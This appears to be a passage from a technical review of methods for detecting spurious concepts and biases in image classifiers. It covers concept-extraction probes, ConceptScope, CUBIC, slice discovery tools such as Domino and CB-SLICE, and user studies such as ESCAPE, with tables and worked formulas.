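Vitry and colleagues tested the probe on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, where each handwritten digit has its own colour in 95% of the training pictures. They first checked whether the factorisation contained the bias at all. On Waterbirds, it reliably produced a concept whose most typical patches were almost entirely background. Concepts that scored above 0.55 were on average more than 80% background, so the researchers made 0.55 the threshold for flagging a concept. They therefore used data with a known bias to set the threshold, although they reused it for CelebA without adjustment.

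The table shows how many concepts they flagged in an average run and how strongly the presence of these concepts correlated with the annotated bias. The correlations are on a scale from 0 to 1, and only statistically significant ones count.

| Classifier and audit set | Concepts flagged | Correlation, flagged concepts | Correlation, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4.3 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
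| CelebA | 3.2 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Biased digits, same bias in audit set | 4.9 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Biased digits, no bias in audit set | 5.7 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Biased digits, different bias in audit set | 2.7 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Unbiased digits, biased audit set | 1.4 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Unbiased digits, unbiased audit set | 2.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The Waterbirds result is good. An image-labelling program described patches from the flagged landbird concepts with words such as "bamboo", and patches from the waterbird concepts with "wave", "sea" and the less helpful "blue whale".

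The probe also missed biases in the digits. Ten digits with ten colours should give about ten biased concepts, but it flagged three to six. It never flagged grey for the digit nine, and Vitry and colleagues suspect that the network treats grey as a default and barely encodes it. In classifiers with no colour bias, one or two concepts still passed the threshold in an average run. None of these scored above 0.7, so a stricter threshold would have avoided the false alarms but missed more real biases.

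CelebA, where the annotated bias is gender, is the hardest case to interpret. One concept that the probe flagged for "blond" shows patches of long blond hair, which the labelling program described as "human hair" and "hair wig". This classifier should use hair colour, but Vitry and colleagues think the concept may capture the length or shape of the hair, which correlates with gender. Colour and shape occupy the same patches, and the factorisation did not separate them.

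The score can also rise for a valid concept. If tall grass hides a duck's feet, the classifier may miss the duck. The gradient step would then add "webbed feet" and raise that concept's score. The probe works best when most mistakes come from the bias rather than from poor views of the object.

The researchers also subtracted the flagged concepts from each picture's activations before the classifier's last stage. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. Removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7% and 45.4%, although the CelebA figure varied widely between runs. For comparison, Sagawa and colleagues' training method, which uses background labels, reaches 91.4% on Waterbirds with a larger network.

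Removing the flagged concepts lowered worst-group accuracy on the biased digits from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the audit set. Random removal lowered it further, so the flagged concepts were related to colour. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and digit shape share directions in this network, and that removing one also damages the other.

The probe works only if the classifier makes mistakes that reveal the spurious concept. In the keyboard example, new pictures from the same source as the training set would all show a cat beside the keyboard, and the classifier would get them right. Somebody would have to add pictures of keyboards without cats to the audit set. Vitry and colleagues recommend such targeted tests for classifiers that make few errors.

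### Sorting a dataset's concepts with ConceptScope

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) looks for biases in a dataset before anyone trains a classifier on it. Its example is leatherback sea turtles in ImageNet, about 75% of which are on beaches and only 15% underwater. ConceptScope extracts concepts with a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's activations, then sorts them for each class into target and context concepts. Target concepts are essential for recognising the class, such as the turtle's shell, and context concepts are all the others. A context concept that is unusually strong in the class counts as a bias.

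To find the target concepts, the program covers up parts of each picture. It uses CLIP to measure how similar the result is to the name of the class. Write P(x) for this similarity, x₋c for the picture with concept c covered and x_c for the picture with everything except c covered. The program averages two ratios over the pictures of the class:

necessity N = average of P(x) / P(x₋c)

sufficiency S = average of P(x_c) / P(x)

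alignment A = (N + S) / 2

Suppose a turtle picture has a similarity of 0.30 to "sea turtle". Covering the shell lowers the similarity to 0.20, and the shell alone scores 0.27. The shell's alignment is (0.30/0.20 + 0.27/0.30) / 2 = 1.2. Covering the sand lowers the similarity only to 0.29, and the sand alone scores 0.15, so its alignment is about 0.77. A concept is a target if its alignment exceeds the class average by a set number of standard deviations.

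The second measure is strength, the average activation of a concept over all pictures of the class. The program flags a context concept as a bias if its strength is at least one standard deviation above the average for the context concepts of that class.

This rule compares sand with the other context concepts in turtle pictures, but not with sand in pictures of other classes. In a dataset of aircraft types, "sky" could therefore count as a bias for every class even though it does not help tell them apart. A flagged concept is common in the class and, by CLIP's measure, inessential, but the rule does not test whether a classifier relies on it.

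In their main test, Choi and Lim ran ConceptScope on datasets with known biases. For each bias concept it had found in the training data, the program retrieved the ten test pictures where that concept was most active. The score is the share of these pictures that contain the annotated bias. ConceptScope reached 100% on Waterbirds and CelebA, as did two earlier programs that start from a trained classifier's errors. On three versions of NICO++, a harder benchmark with more varied contexts, it reached 73% to 74%, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier program. The test doesn't measure how often ConceptScope mistakes a target for a bias or a bias for a target.

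On datasets without annotated biases, the program reported that necklaces often appear with mannequins and that many pictures of ice rinks show New York City. It found 2.45 bias concepts per class on average. Nobody knows the full list of biases in these datasets, so we can't compute how many it missed.

Choi and Lim also tested 34 existing ImageNet classifiers on four groups of pictures. Accuracy was highest when target and bias concepts were both strong, followed by strong targets with weak biases, weak targets with strong biases, and both weak. This suggests that the classifiers get some help from bias concepts but depend more on targets, as expected if the sorting of concepts into targets and biases is roughly right.

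### Comparing words with the classifier's direction

CUBIC needs neither mistakes nor pictures that break the bias. Méndez and colleagues examine a simple kind of classifier, one that separates two classes with a flat boundary in CLIP's space. The vector n at right angles to this boundary points towards class 1. Because CLIP places text in the same space, they can measure whether adding a phrase to a description moves it in that direction:

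score(C) = n · (t(L, C) − t(L)) / ‖t(L, C) − t(L)‖

Here t is CLIP's vector for a text, L is a word that fits every picture in the dataset, such as "bird", and C is the concept. The vector n has length 1, so the score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions and lies between −1 and 1.

For example, suppose n = (0.8, 0.6) points towards "waterbird". If adding "lake" to "bird" moves the text vector by (3, 4), which has length 5, the score is (0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4) / 5 = 0.96. If adding "forest" moves it by (−3, 0), the score is −0.8, and the negative sign indicates "landbird". Real scores are much smaller because the space has 512 dimensions. On Waterbirds, "presidential yacht" scored 0.164 and "yellow forest" scored −0.190.

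Concepts that the classifier should use also score high. In a classifier for glasses, "spectacles" and "blonde hair" might both rank near the top. Méndez and colleagues therefore use BART-Large-MNLI, a language model that can sort text into categories it was not specifically trained on, to label each phrase as related or unrelated to glasses. They keep only the unrelated phrases as possible biases.

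A concept can be related to a class without being valid evidence for it. "Lake" is related to "waterbird", for example, so this kind of filter might discard the bias being searched for. Méndez and colleagues do not report a separate test of the filter.

They tested the whole method on 12 versions of Waterbirds and more than 4,000 versions of CelebA, in which they varied how closely a concept went with the class. To measure each classifier's actual bias towards a concept, they compared its accuracy with and without that concept:

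Δ = 100 × [(TPR_with − TPR_without) − (TNR_with − TNR_without)] / 2

TPR is the share of class 1 that the classifier labels correctly, and TNR is the same share for class 0. Suppose it correctly labels 95% of waterbirds on water but 45% on land, and 50% of landbirds on water but 98% on land. Then Δ = 100 × (0.50 + 0.48) / 2 = 49.

The table shows how often the concept with the largest actual bias was among the program's top one, three or five answers. B2T and DrML are earlier methods. B2T takes keywords from captions of misclassified pictures, and DrML tests a list of candidate biases that somebody supplies.

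| Dataset and task | Method | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, with a list of candidates | CUBIC | 31.1% | 57.8% | 73.1% |
| | DrML | 27.2% | 49.4% | 67.0% |
| CelebA, no list | CUBIC | 21.3% | 32.4% | 37.3% |
| | B2T | 4.4% | 9.3% | 14.5% |
| Waterbirds, no list | CUBIC | 29.2% | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| | B2T | 33.3% | 54.2% | 62.5% |

CUBIC usually beats the alternatives, but it does much worse on CelebA without a good list of candidate biases. Its five guesses include the main bias in 73.1% of cases with a list, but only 37.3% without one. A person who can name twenty plausible biases has therefore already done much of the work of finding the main one.

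The scores are more reliable for comparing classifiers than for judging whether a single classifier is biased. Across the 12 Waterbirds versions, the ranking by score agreed almost perfectly with the ranking by actual bias (a rank correlation of 0.99). But one classifier scored −0.002 for water, which looks like no bias, when its actual bias was −11.4.

### Whether any program works without outside knowledge

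All three programs define the class using information from outside the biased training pictures. The gradient probe uses the audit labels. Whoever labelled a duck in a field "waterbird" also decided that a waterbird doesn't need water. ConceptScope uses CLIP to determine what belongs to "sea turtle", and CUBIC uses a language model to determine which phrases go with a class name.

The keyboard example shows why something like this is unavoidable. If the class with the cats and keyboards is meant to be "keyboard", the cat is spurious, but if it is meant to be "cat", the keyboard is. The pictures, the numbered labels and the trained classifier are the same either way, so a program that uses only these must be wrong in one of the two cases.

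In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) describe their method as the first that aims to uncover spurious correlations without domain knowledge. They use a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The fixed weights in this model show how strongly one concept feeds into another across a network's layers. For each class, they look for concepts that have a large weight but rarely occur with the class. In an ImageNet classifier, they found "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds, as earlier researchers had.

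Chen and colleagues' method gets its outside knowledge from the pictures they use to count how often concepts occur together. To avoid the bias of any single dataset, they combine pictures of the class from three collections, all labelled by people. If they counted in the keyboard training data instead, the cat would have a large weight and occur in every picture, so their rule would classify it as causal. The rule could also flag valid evidence that is merely rare, such as a marking that only a few birds of a species have. The published examples cover only two classes, so it is hard to tell how often either error happens.

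Other researchers supply the knowledge more openly. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) instructs a language model to give high scores only to candidate concepts that are visible, help to distinguish the classes and are free of shortcuts such as backgrounds. Ruling out backgrounds works for bird species but would be wrong for a classifier of landscapes. *ZIN* (2022) uses additional information about each example to divide the data into environments between which the link between a spurious feature and the label changes. If that information were where each photograph was taken, the link between cows and grass might hold on farms and fail in deserts. A person still has to choose information that exposes the bias.

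### When the extracted concepts are the true ones

A ranking is of little use if the extracted vectors mix the bird with its background, which can happen with the factorisation from the beginning. Suppose the only patches are (2, 3, 2) and (4, 3, 3), both of which show webbed feet in water. The vectors for water and feet, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), reproduce them exactly with weights of (1, 1) and (2, 1). But the program could just as well use the two patches themselves as its concept vectors. The error would still be zero, and both concepts would then mean "feet in water".

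Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, worked out when a method is certain to recover the true concepts. They assume that a picture comes from a list z of true components, such as wingspan and beak length, and that the network encodes these components linearly in its activations e. If the rows of M are the extracted concept vectors, success means:

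M e = P S z

S rescales the components and P reorders them, so each extracted concept corresponds to exactly one true component. Four methods guarantee this, each under its own conditions.

| Method | What the true components must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | They are uncorrelated, differ in variance and lie at right angles in the activations |
| Independent component analysis | They are statistically independent, and at most one follows a normal distribution |
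| Disjoint mechanisms | Small changes in different components affect different pixels |
| Independent mechanisms | Small changes affect the picture in mutually perpendicular ways, and their relative strengths vary between pictures |

Leemann and colleagues developed the last two methods for extracting concepts from trained networks, and both also require that the network respond only to changes in the true components. Their motivating example is a classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, because most jack-o'-lanterns in its training data had dark backgrounds. Darkness and jack-o'-lanterns are correlated, so the two classical methods may not separate them. Spurious concepts usually occur together with valid ones, so searches for them regularly face this problem.

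The disjoint mechanisms condition fits backgrounds, because the bird and the water occupy different pixels, but not hair length and colour, which change the same pixels. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures rarely meet their conditions strictly.

The tests used generated pictures of simple shapes and a score that reaches 1 when each extracted concept matches one true component. In one experiment, a classifier was trained on pictures where the colours of the floor and the background were correlated. The disjoint method scored between 0.39 and 0.44, and independent component analysis scored between 0.31 and 0.41. Without the correlation, the disjoint method scored 0.37 and independent component analysis scored 0.65. The disjoint method therefore helps when the colours are correlated, but its scores are still far from the 1 that would show a clean separation.

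A simple way to check a sparse autoencoder is to train it twice and compare the results. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) did this with CLIP activations in *Beyond SAEs*. Only about 4,000 of a standard autoencoder's 12,288 concept vectors reappeared in similar form in other training runs. On artificial data with known concepts, the similarity between the true and recovered vectors was 0.98 for about 3,000 concepts but only 0.37 for about 12,000.

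Their alternative computes the best concept activations for each picture separately, instead of estimating them in a single pass through an encoder. It recovered the artificial concepts almost perfectly and produced about 9,000 consistent vectors on CLIP. Choi and colleagues note that consistency alone does not prove the concepts are the true ones, since a method could make the same mistake every time.

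The instability may matter less for strong biases. ConceptScope averages its results over four separately trained autoencoders, whose scores barely differed. A concept as common as a water background probably turns up in some form in every run, while rare concepts are more likely to appear in one run but not the next.

### How much of the classifier an explanation reproduces

Well-separated concepts can still leave out much of what the classifier uses. Kumar and Ahuja measure this by rebuilding the classifier's output for each class i from the explanation alone:

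ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ sₖ

Here sₖ is the picture's score for concept k, and αᵢₖ is the importance that the explanation gives this concept for class i. The formula is deliberately simple, because a reader has to make the same connection mentally. They then convert the outputs into probabilities and compare these with the classifier's own:

error = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

If the classifier gives "bus" 70% and "beach" 30% but the explanation implies 50% each, the error is ½ (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The largest possible error is 1.

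Kumar and Ahuja applied seven methods to a classifier for everyday objects, with five concepts per class. The table shows four of these methods. MCD describes each concept by several directions instead of one. CRAFT is the factorisation method that Vitry and colleagues adapted.

| Method | Probability error | Same top class as the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
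| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |

ICE and CRAFT usually reproduce the classifier's top answer but get its probabilities badly wrong. With more concepts, both methods improved only slightly or became worse on at least one measure.

Earlier evaluations were more favourable, but Kumar and Ahuja show why they deserve little trust. They took an explanation that was perfect by construction and replaced parts of it with random numbers. The measure that ICE's developers used still gave a perfect score when all the importances were random, because it doesn't use them. By another measure, the top class was right for 9.0% of pictures with the perfect explanation and for 97.6% with a completely random one.

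They also object to tests that delete a concept and observe the effect, because it is unclear how to remove a concept cleanly and the altered input may be unlike anything the model was trained on. The same objection applies to ConceptScope's alignment measure, which depends on covering parts of pictures.

CRAFT's error is large partly because it learns concepts from pictures of one class, and those concepts fit other pictures poorly. The gradient probe has a similar weakness, because it factorises only pictures that the classifier assigned to the class and then uses the resulting concepts to describe false negatives, all of which were excluded from the factorisation.

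However, CRAFT's error of 0.878 does not apply directly to the probe. Vitry and colleagues use ten concepts per class on photographs, and they subtract the flagged concepts from the classifier's activations instead of replacing the activations with concepts. This keeps the classifier accurate, but it also leaves in any bias that the factorisation failed to capture, and the probe cannot rank that bias.

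## How people search for biased concepts with interactive tools

A person who looks through a classifier's mistakes can name a concept that no program has extracted and no existing list includes. In *ESCAPE*, Ahn, Xu and colleagues (2023) built an interactive tool for this search and tested how many planted biases people found with it.

### How ESCAPE works

ESCAPE shows a user how a classifier handles a set of test pictures. The search has four stages:

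1. Find the trouble. A table of actual against predicted classes, called a confusion matrix, shows which classes the classifier mixes up. The tool highlights mistakes made with high confidence.
2. Compare pictures. A scatter plot puts pictures with similar activations close together. When the user clicks on a region, the tool sorts its pictures into four panels, such as "cats classified as cats" and "cats classified as dogs". If the misclassified cats are all on grass, and so are the dogs, the user may suspect grass.
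3. Define the concept. The tool cuts the pictures into segments. The user collects a few that show grass and names them, and their average activations become the concept vector.
4. Check the suspicion. A plot shows whether the concept goes more with one class than the other in the training pictures, and how strongly it influences the mistakes.

The user can then have the tool subtract the concept's direction from the activations of training pictures where the concept is strong. Doing this for grass in 200 pictures raised a cat-and-dog classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 93.2%. With 200 random pictures instead, accuracy fell to 91.5%.

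### The search for five planted biases

Ahn and colleagues planted the biases by removing pictures from the training set. For example, removing the pictures of cats on grass makes grass a sign of a dog. They tied grass, people, and jeans or sky blue to dogs, and cages and red or pink objects to cats.

The participants were 22 students with experience in machine learning or statistics. Eleven used ESCAPE, and the other eleven used a basic tool that showed a confusion matrix and a list of pictures, each with its true class, predicted class and the classifier's confidence. Sessions lasted an hour, including a 15-minute introduction. For this part, neither group received concepts to choose from.

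| Planted bias | Found with ESCAPE | Found with the basic tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cage, tied to cats | 8 of 11 people | 2 of 11 |
| Grass, tied to dogs | 7 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Person, tied to dogs | 6 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Red or pink object, tied to cats | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Jeans or sky blue, tied to dogs | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| All five together | 22 of 55 (40%) | 8 of 55 (15%) |

ESCAPE helped most with cages and grass. Almost nobody found the two colour biases with either tool. Ahn and colleagues suggest that these colours were less noticeable in the test pictures, since they were the least biased towards one class.

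Participants relied partly on common sense, for example that cats live indoors and are likely to be in a cage. This may have helped them identify cages and grass, but nothing people know about pets would lead them to suspect jeans. Together they came up with 26 distinct concepts, including "triangle ear", "tongue", "facing front" and combinations such as black fur without a person.

### Precision and recall for named biases

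Precision is the share of a person's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the biases that the person found:

precision = planted biases named / all concepts named as biases

recall = planted biases named / all planted biases

Someone who names grass, cages and triangular ears has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 2/5.

Ahn and colleagues report a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.39 but give no formula for either. The recall matches the result for the ESCAPE group, which found 22 of 55. The same calculation gives only 0.15 for the basic tool, so 0.39 describes people using a specialised tool.

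A precision of 0.75 means a named concept is usually worth investigating. A recall of 0.39 means the search typically finds two of five biases, so a classifier may still have several after a practitioner fixes all the ones they noticed.

Asking more people helps only with some biases. Suppose three ESCAPE users search separately, each with the success rates in the table. At least one of them would notice the cages 98% of the time (1 − (3/11)³), the grass 95%, the people 91% and the red or pink objects 25%. Together they would find an average of 3.1 of the five biases, a recall of 0.62. They would still miss the jeans, and they would give more wrong answers in total than a single user.

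The precision is harder to interpret because a classifier can pick up biases that nobody planted. In a separate case study, an expert used ESCAPE to look up the pictures most associated with "cage". The pictures also showed tiles, leashes and rugs, which suggests that the classifier had learned stripes and grids in general. A participant who answered "rugs" would have found a real pattern but might not have received credit for it.

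### Grouping a classifier's errors automatically

Slice discovery is the automatic search for groups of similar inputs, called slices, on which a classifier does badly. A slice might consist of waterbirds on land. It shows where the classifier fails, but someone still has to conclude that the classifier relies on water.

The program Domino, presented by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, turns each picture into a CLIP vector z. It then looks for slices that make the following product as large as possible over all pictures, after adding it up over the slices:

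P(slice) · P(z | slice) · P(y | slice)^γ · P(ŷ | slice)^γ

Here y is the true class and ŷ is the predicted class. The second factor favours slices of similar-looking pictures, and the last two favour slices whose pictures share the same kind of error. A larger γ gives more weight to the errors.

To describe a slice, Domino subtracts the average vector of its most common class from the slice's own average. It then picks the phrase whose CLIP vector has the largest inner product with the difference. If a slice of waterbirds averages (1, 4) and all waterbirds average (3, 3), the difference is (−2, 1). The phrase "forest" at (−1, 1) scores 3 and "lake" at (2, 0) scores −4, so Domino picks "forest".

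Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with planted slices, using faces, everyday photographs, chest x-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The settings closest to a spurious concept were those where the class was correlated with another attribute. In the correlated settings with faces or everyday photographs, Domino's top phrase was the right name or a synonym 41% of the time, and the name was among its top ten phrases 55% of the time. However, sorting the pictures by their cell in the confusion matrix recovered the slices in these correlated settings better than Domino's grouping did.

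### Comparing people with slice discovery

Ahn and colleagues conclude that people name concepts precisely but have lower recall, and add that automatic methods still miss over 60% of slices. They cite an unrelated 2014 paper called *Domino* for this figure, but the figure fits the result in Eyuboglu and colleagues' paper of the same name.

Recall was similar for people (39%) and Domino (36%), but the two figures are only indirectly comparable. Ahn and colleagues used cats and dogs, while Eyuboglu and colleagues did not. People also had to name a concept, whereas Domino only had to find a slice made up largely of the right pictures. Many of Domino's settings involved rare or mislabelled groups instead of spurious concepts.

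The success rate of slice discovery depends heavily on the data. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on generated pictures of simple shapes, deliberately mislabelling some groups so that the classifiers would fail on them. Because they knew every such blind spot, they could also count false discoveries. They then ran a similar test on COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

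| Program | Blind spots found, shapes | False discoveries, shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

The drop on photographs came despite a more lenient standard. With the shapes, at least 80% of a slice's pictures had to come from the blind spot, and the slices that met this threshold had to cover at least 80% of the blind spot. With the photographs, both thresholds were 50%. It is unknown how many discoveries on the photographs were false, because a classifier trained on real photographs may have blind spots that nobody planted.

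The software was very precise, at least on the shapes, which is evidence against a general rule that people are more precise than programs. Plumb and colleagues also found that programs usually did worse when a classifier had several blind spots or when a blind spot was more specific, such as "elephants with people" instead of "zebras". The programs often merged several blind spots into one slice. The participants in the ESCAPE study faced five biases at once, so that test would probably have been difficult for a program too.

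### Slices in a concept bottleneck

Recent software does better when it has a list of concepts to work with. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, look for slices in a concept bottleneck model:

1. Take the pictures that the model misclassifies, and estimate how much each concept affects the prediction. Keep the concepts with the largest effects for each class.
2. Group the pictures by their scores on these concepts, favouring groups that share both the true and the predicted concept values.
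3. Describe each group by the concepts that would most change a picture's membership in it.

The effect in step 1 is an expected value:

effect = (1 − ĉ) · D(absent) + ĉ · D(present)

The model gives the concept a probability ĉ of being present. D measures how far the class probabilities move when someone sets the concept to absent or present. If the model gives water a 99% probability of being present, the effect of removing it gets a weight of only 1%. A spurious concept can therefore get a low score when the model detects it reliably.

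Konforti and colleagues evaluate the slices with a measure called precision@10:

precision@10 = average over planted slices of the best match among the discovered slices

The match is the share of a discovered slice's ten most typical pictures that belong to the planted slice. If the best matches for two planted slices contain nine and seven correct pictures, the score is the average of 0.9 and 0.7, which is 0.8. The table compares CB-SLICE with Domino on the same bottleneck models, which the researchers trained either in two stages or all at once.

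| Dataset | Domino, two stages | CB-SLICE, two stages | Domino, all at once | CB-SLICE, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Pairs of digits | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Despite its name, this measure is closer to recall with partial credit than to the precision in the ESCAPE study. It keeps only the best match for each planted slice, so returning a dozen extra meaningless slices would not change a program's score.

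CB-SLICE also needs labels for every relevant concept. The researchers supplied labels for the background in Waterbirds, the indoor and outdoor attributes in MetaShift and the colour red for the digits. Someone had therefore already proposed the biased concepts, whereas the ESCAPE participants had to propose them themselves.

The explanations can still be informative. In one slice of landbirds that the model misclassified as waterbirds, CB-SLICE identified the concept "medium size", which the model had wrongly predicted. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone does not explain the errors, and a person who looked at the same pictures and answered "water" would have been only partly right.

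### Whether slices lead people to correct hypotheses

Slice discovery helps practitioners only if they draw the right conclusions from the slices they look at. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether 15 computer science students could do this with a model that detects objects in COCO photographs. The researchers planted no biases, so the model's errors had developed naturally.

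Each student saw the 20 most typical pictures from each of 12 slices. The slices came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random selection of the model's errors, but the students did not know which. For each slice, they described a group of pictures on which they thought the model did badly, such as broccoli on pizza.

Johnson and colleagues searched for photographs that matched each of the 180 descriptions and found enough to check 136 of them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on typical photographs of the same object.

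| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The 73% is a kind of precision, but it measures something different from the 0.75 in the ESCAPE study, because a student could correctly say that the model fails on broccoli on pizza without knowing which concept misled it. Recall is unknown because nobody has a full list of this model's weaknesses.

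Slices that looked convincing were no more reliable than others. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on Domino or PlaneSpot. To show how this can happen, Plumb and colleagues describe a classifier that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. If a program collects the other 10% into a slice, a viewer sees only mistakes and would easily conclude that the classifier cannot handle pictures of zebras with people.

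People also interpreted the same pictures differently. Three students saw each slice, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices and all different for 30%. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend that users test their hypotheses on new pictures, including ones that might contradict them. They also suggest that a team could discuss its competing explanations.

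Few other studies check whether people's conclusions are correct. In *HiBug2* (2025), for example, four practitioners used two slice discovery tools and rated which they preferred.

People can also help to form the slices. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) study a procedure in which a program proposes errors that may belong together and a person checks whether they do. In a test on errors in detecting toxic comments, the procedure achieved competitive accuracy for several slices with only 2% to 10% of the available labels for slice membership. This reduces checking, but the test used slices that people had already defined.

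### How practitioners look for bugs

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues held 18 one-hour sessions in which machine learning practitioners used several kinds of explanation at once to examine a classifier for ten bird species. The practitioners had to decide whether a company could use the classifier and what needed fixing.

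The researchers had planted several kinds of bug. Every training picture of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus and no other training picture did, but some test pictures of the woodpecker had no cactus. The classifier also recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them, which caused no visible errors because the test pictures showed water too. Other bugs involved valid but incomplete evidence, such as the red colour of male pine grosbeaks, which the yellow females lack.

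The tool offered a confusion matrix, heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each answer, and lists of concepts with how often the classifier used each one. Crowd workers had named the concepts by looking at heatmaps. Participants could also search for a concept or read what an expert would look for in each species.

About two thirds of the participants identified bugs. Participants earned one point for a bug with a suitable fix and half a point for a bug alone. The average score was 3.5 and the maximum was 7. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers raised four specific failures after letting participants explore freely. The study also had no comparison group with a simpler tool, so it did not measure how much the explanations helped.

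Most participants started with a cell of the confusion matrix where the classifier had made mistakes. They compared the pictures and heatmaps for the two classes involved, formed a hypothesis and checked it against more pictures or the list of concepts. Others began with the list and then looked at individual pictures. Five participants used the list to quickly spot suspicious entries such as "cactus" and "water". Only half used the search function, mainly to test a suspicion they already had.

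Participants rarely considered that a classifier could give a correct answer for a bad reason unless the researchers prompted them. Some found such cases by accident while investigating a visible error. ESCAPE and slice discovery, like the gradient probe, start from mistakes, so they could easily miss the water behind the mergansers.

Some participants drew the wrong conclusions from the explanations. One decided after a few pictures that the classifier relied too much on colour, then looked only for confirmation and never worked out which colours or species were affected. Others assumed that whatever the heatmap highlighted in a correctly classified picture was valid evidence.

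Experience with image classifiers helped people find bugs, but not always. Several people who had little of it did not know where to begin and found at most one bug. Three of the most experienced participants found fewer than two, because they did not think examining the classifier's features was the right way to look for bugs. Balayn and colleagues left these three out of their plots.

### Using people's concepts to repair the training data

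Concepts that people name can also guide the creation of new training pictures. In *Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment* (2026), Chai, Qi and colleagues present a framework called AACA, which they tested on a classifier for 12 types of indoor scene:

1. Crowd workers look at a picture and a heatmap of what influenced the classifier. They write down a concept that misled it and one that it should have used. In the researchers' example, the classifier took an art studio for a museum because of a leather bag, and the valid concept was "camera".
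2. A vote selects the ten most frequent concepts of each kind for every scene.
3. An image generator produces pictures from the valid concepts, for example of an art studio containing a camera.
4. A program selects generated pictures that the classifier finds difficult and that do not resemble the misleading concepts. The researchers add these to the training data and retrain the classifier.

Workers annotated 240 pictures. Accuracy rose from 86.75% to 89.92% with 1,500 selected pictures. When GPT-4 listed ten concepts for each scene instead, accuracy reached at most 87.42%. Chai and colleagues conclude that human involvement remains crucial, possibly because people name finer details, such as "laptop" where GPT-4 lists "computer".

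Their own results make this conclusion doubtful. Without the selection in step 4, the pictures based on people's concepts reached 87.57% at best, almost the same as GPT-4's. With 1,500 pictures, they reached only 86.44%, which is below the original classifier. Most of the gain therefore depends on the selection. GPT-4 also had less information, since it listed typical concepts for each scene without seeing the heatmaps shown to the workers.

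It is also unclear whether the gain comes from removing biases. The added pictures brought the mix of objects in the training data closer to that in the validation data, reducing a standard measure of the difference by 45%. This could raise accuracy even if the workers were wrong about what misled the classifier. Chai and colleagues planted no biases, so they could not measure the precision or recall of the workers' answers. A camera is not an obvious sign of an art studio, and adding many pictures of studios with cameras could teach the classifier a new shortcut.

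## Whether people recognise a bias in the concepts they are shown

Practitioners who search through a classifier's mistakes have to think of a feature, such as a cactus or a cage, before they can check whether it matters. The task should be easier if they are given a few attributes and asked only which ones the classifier uses. Sixt and colleagues gave people this task using images of abstract animals called Peeky and Stretchy, and compared three ways of displaying what a classifier had learned. People did worse than if they had guessed when the display showed concepts that a program had extracted from the network.

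### Measuring which attributes the classifier uses

Sixt and colleagues linked colour to the animals in pictures with ambiguous legs. They also linked block shape to the animals, but only in pictures with clear legs, where Peekies have mostly cubic blocks and Stretchies mostly round ones. Block shape is random when the legs are ambiguous, so it does not help the classifier. Background and posture have no link to either animal.

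A network may not use every pattern in its training data, so the researchers measured its use of each attribute directly. They changed one attribute of a picture, kept the rest fixed and recorded the change in the classifier's output, a number that is high for one animal and low for the other. R² in the table is the share of the variation in these output changes that a straight line explains. It is close to 1 if making an animal redder always changes the output in the same direction and in proportion, and close to 0 if the output rises in some pictures and falls in others.

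| Attribute | Pictures where the answer changed | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.006 |
| Posture (bending) | 3.6% | 0.000 |

Sixt and colleagues treated legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. Bending an animal changes the classifier's answer almost as often as changing the shape of its blocks, but in no consistent direction.

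Here a program recognised the colour bias clearly, but only because it could redraw the same animal in another colour.

### The three displays

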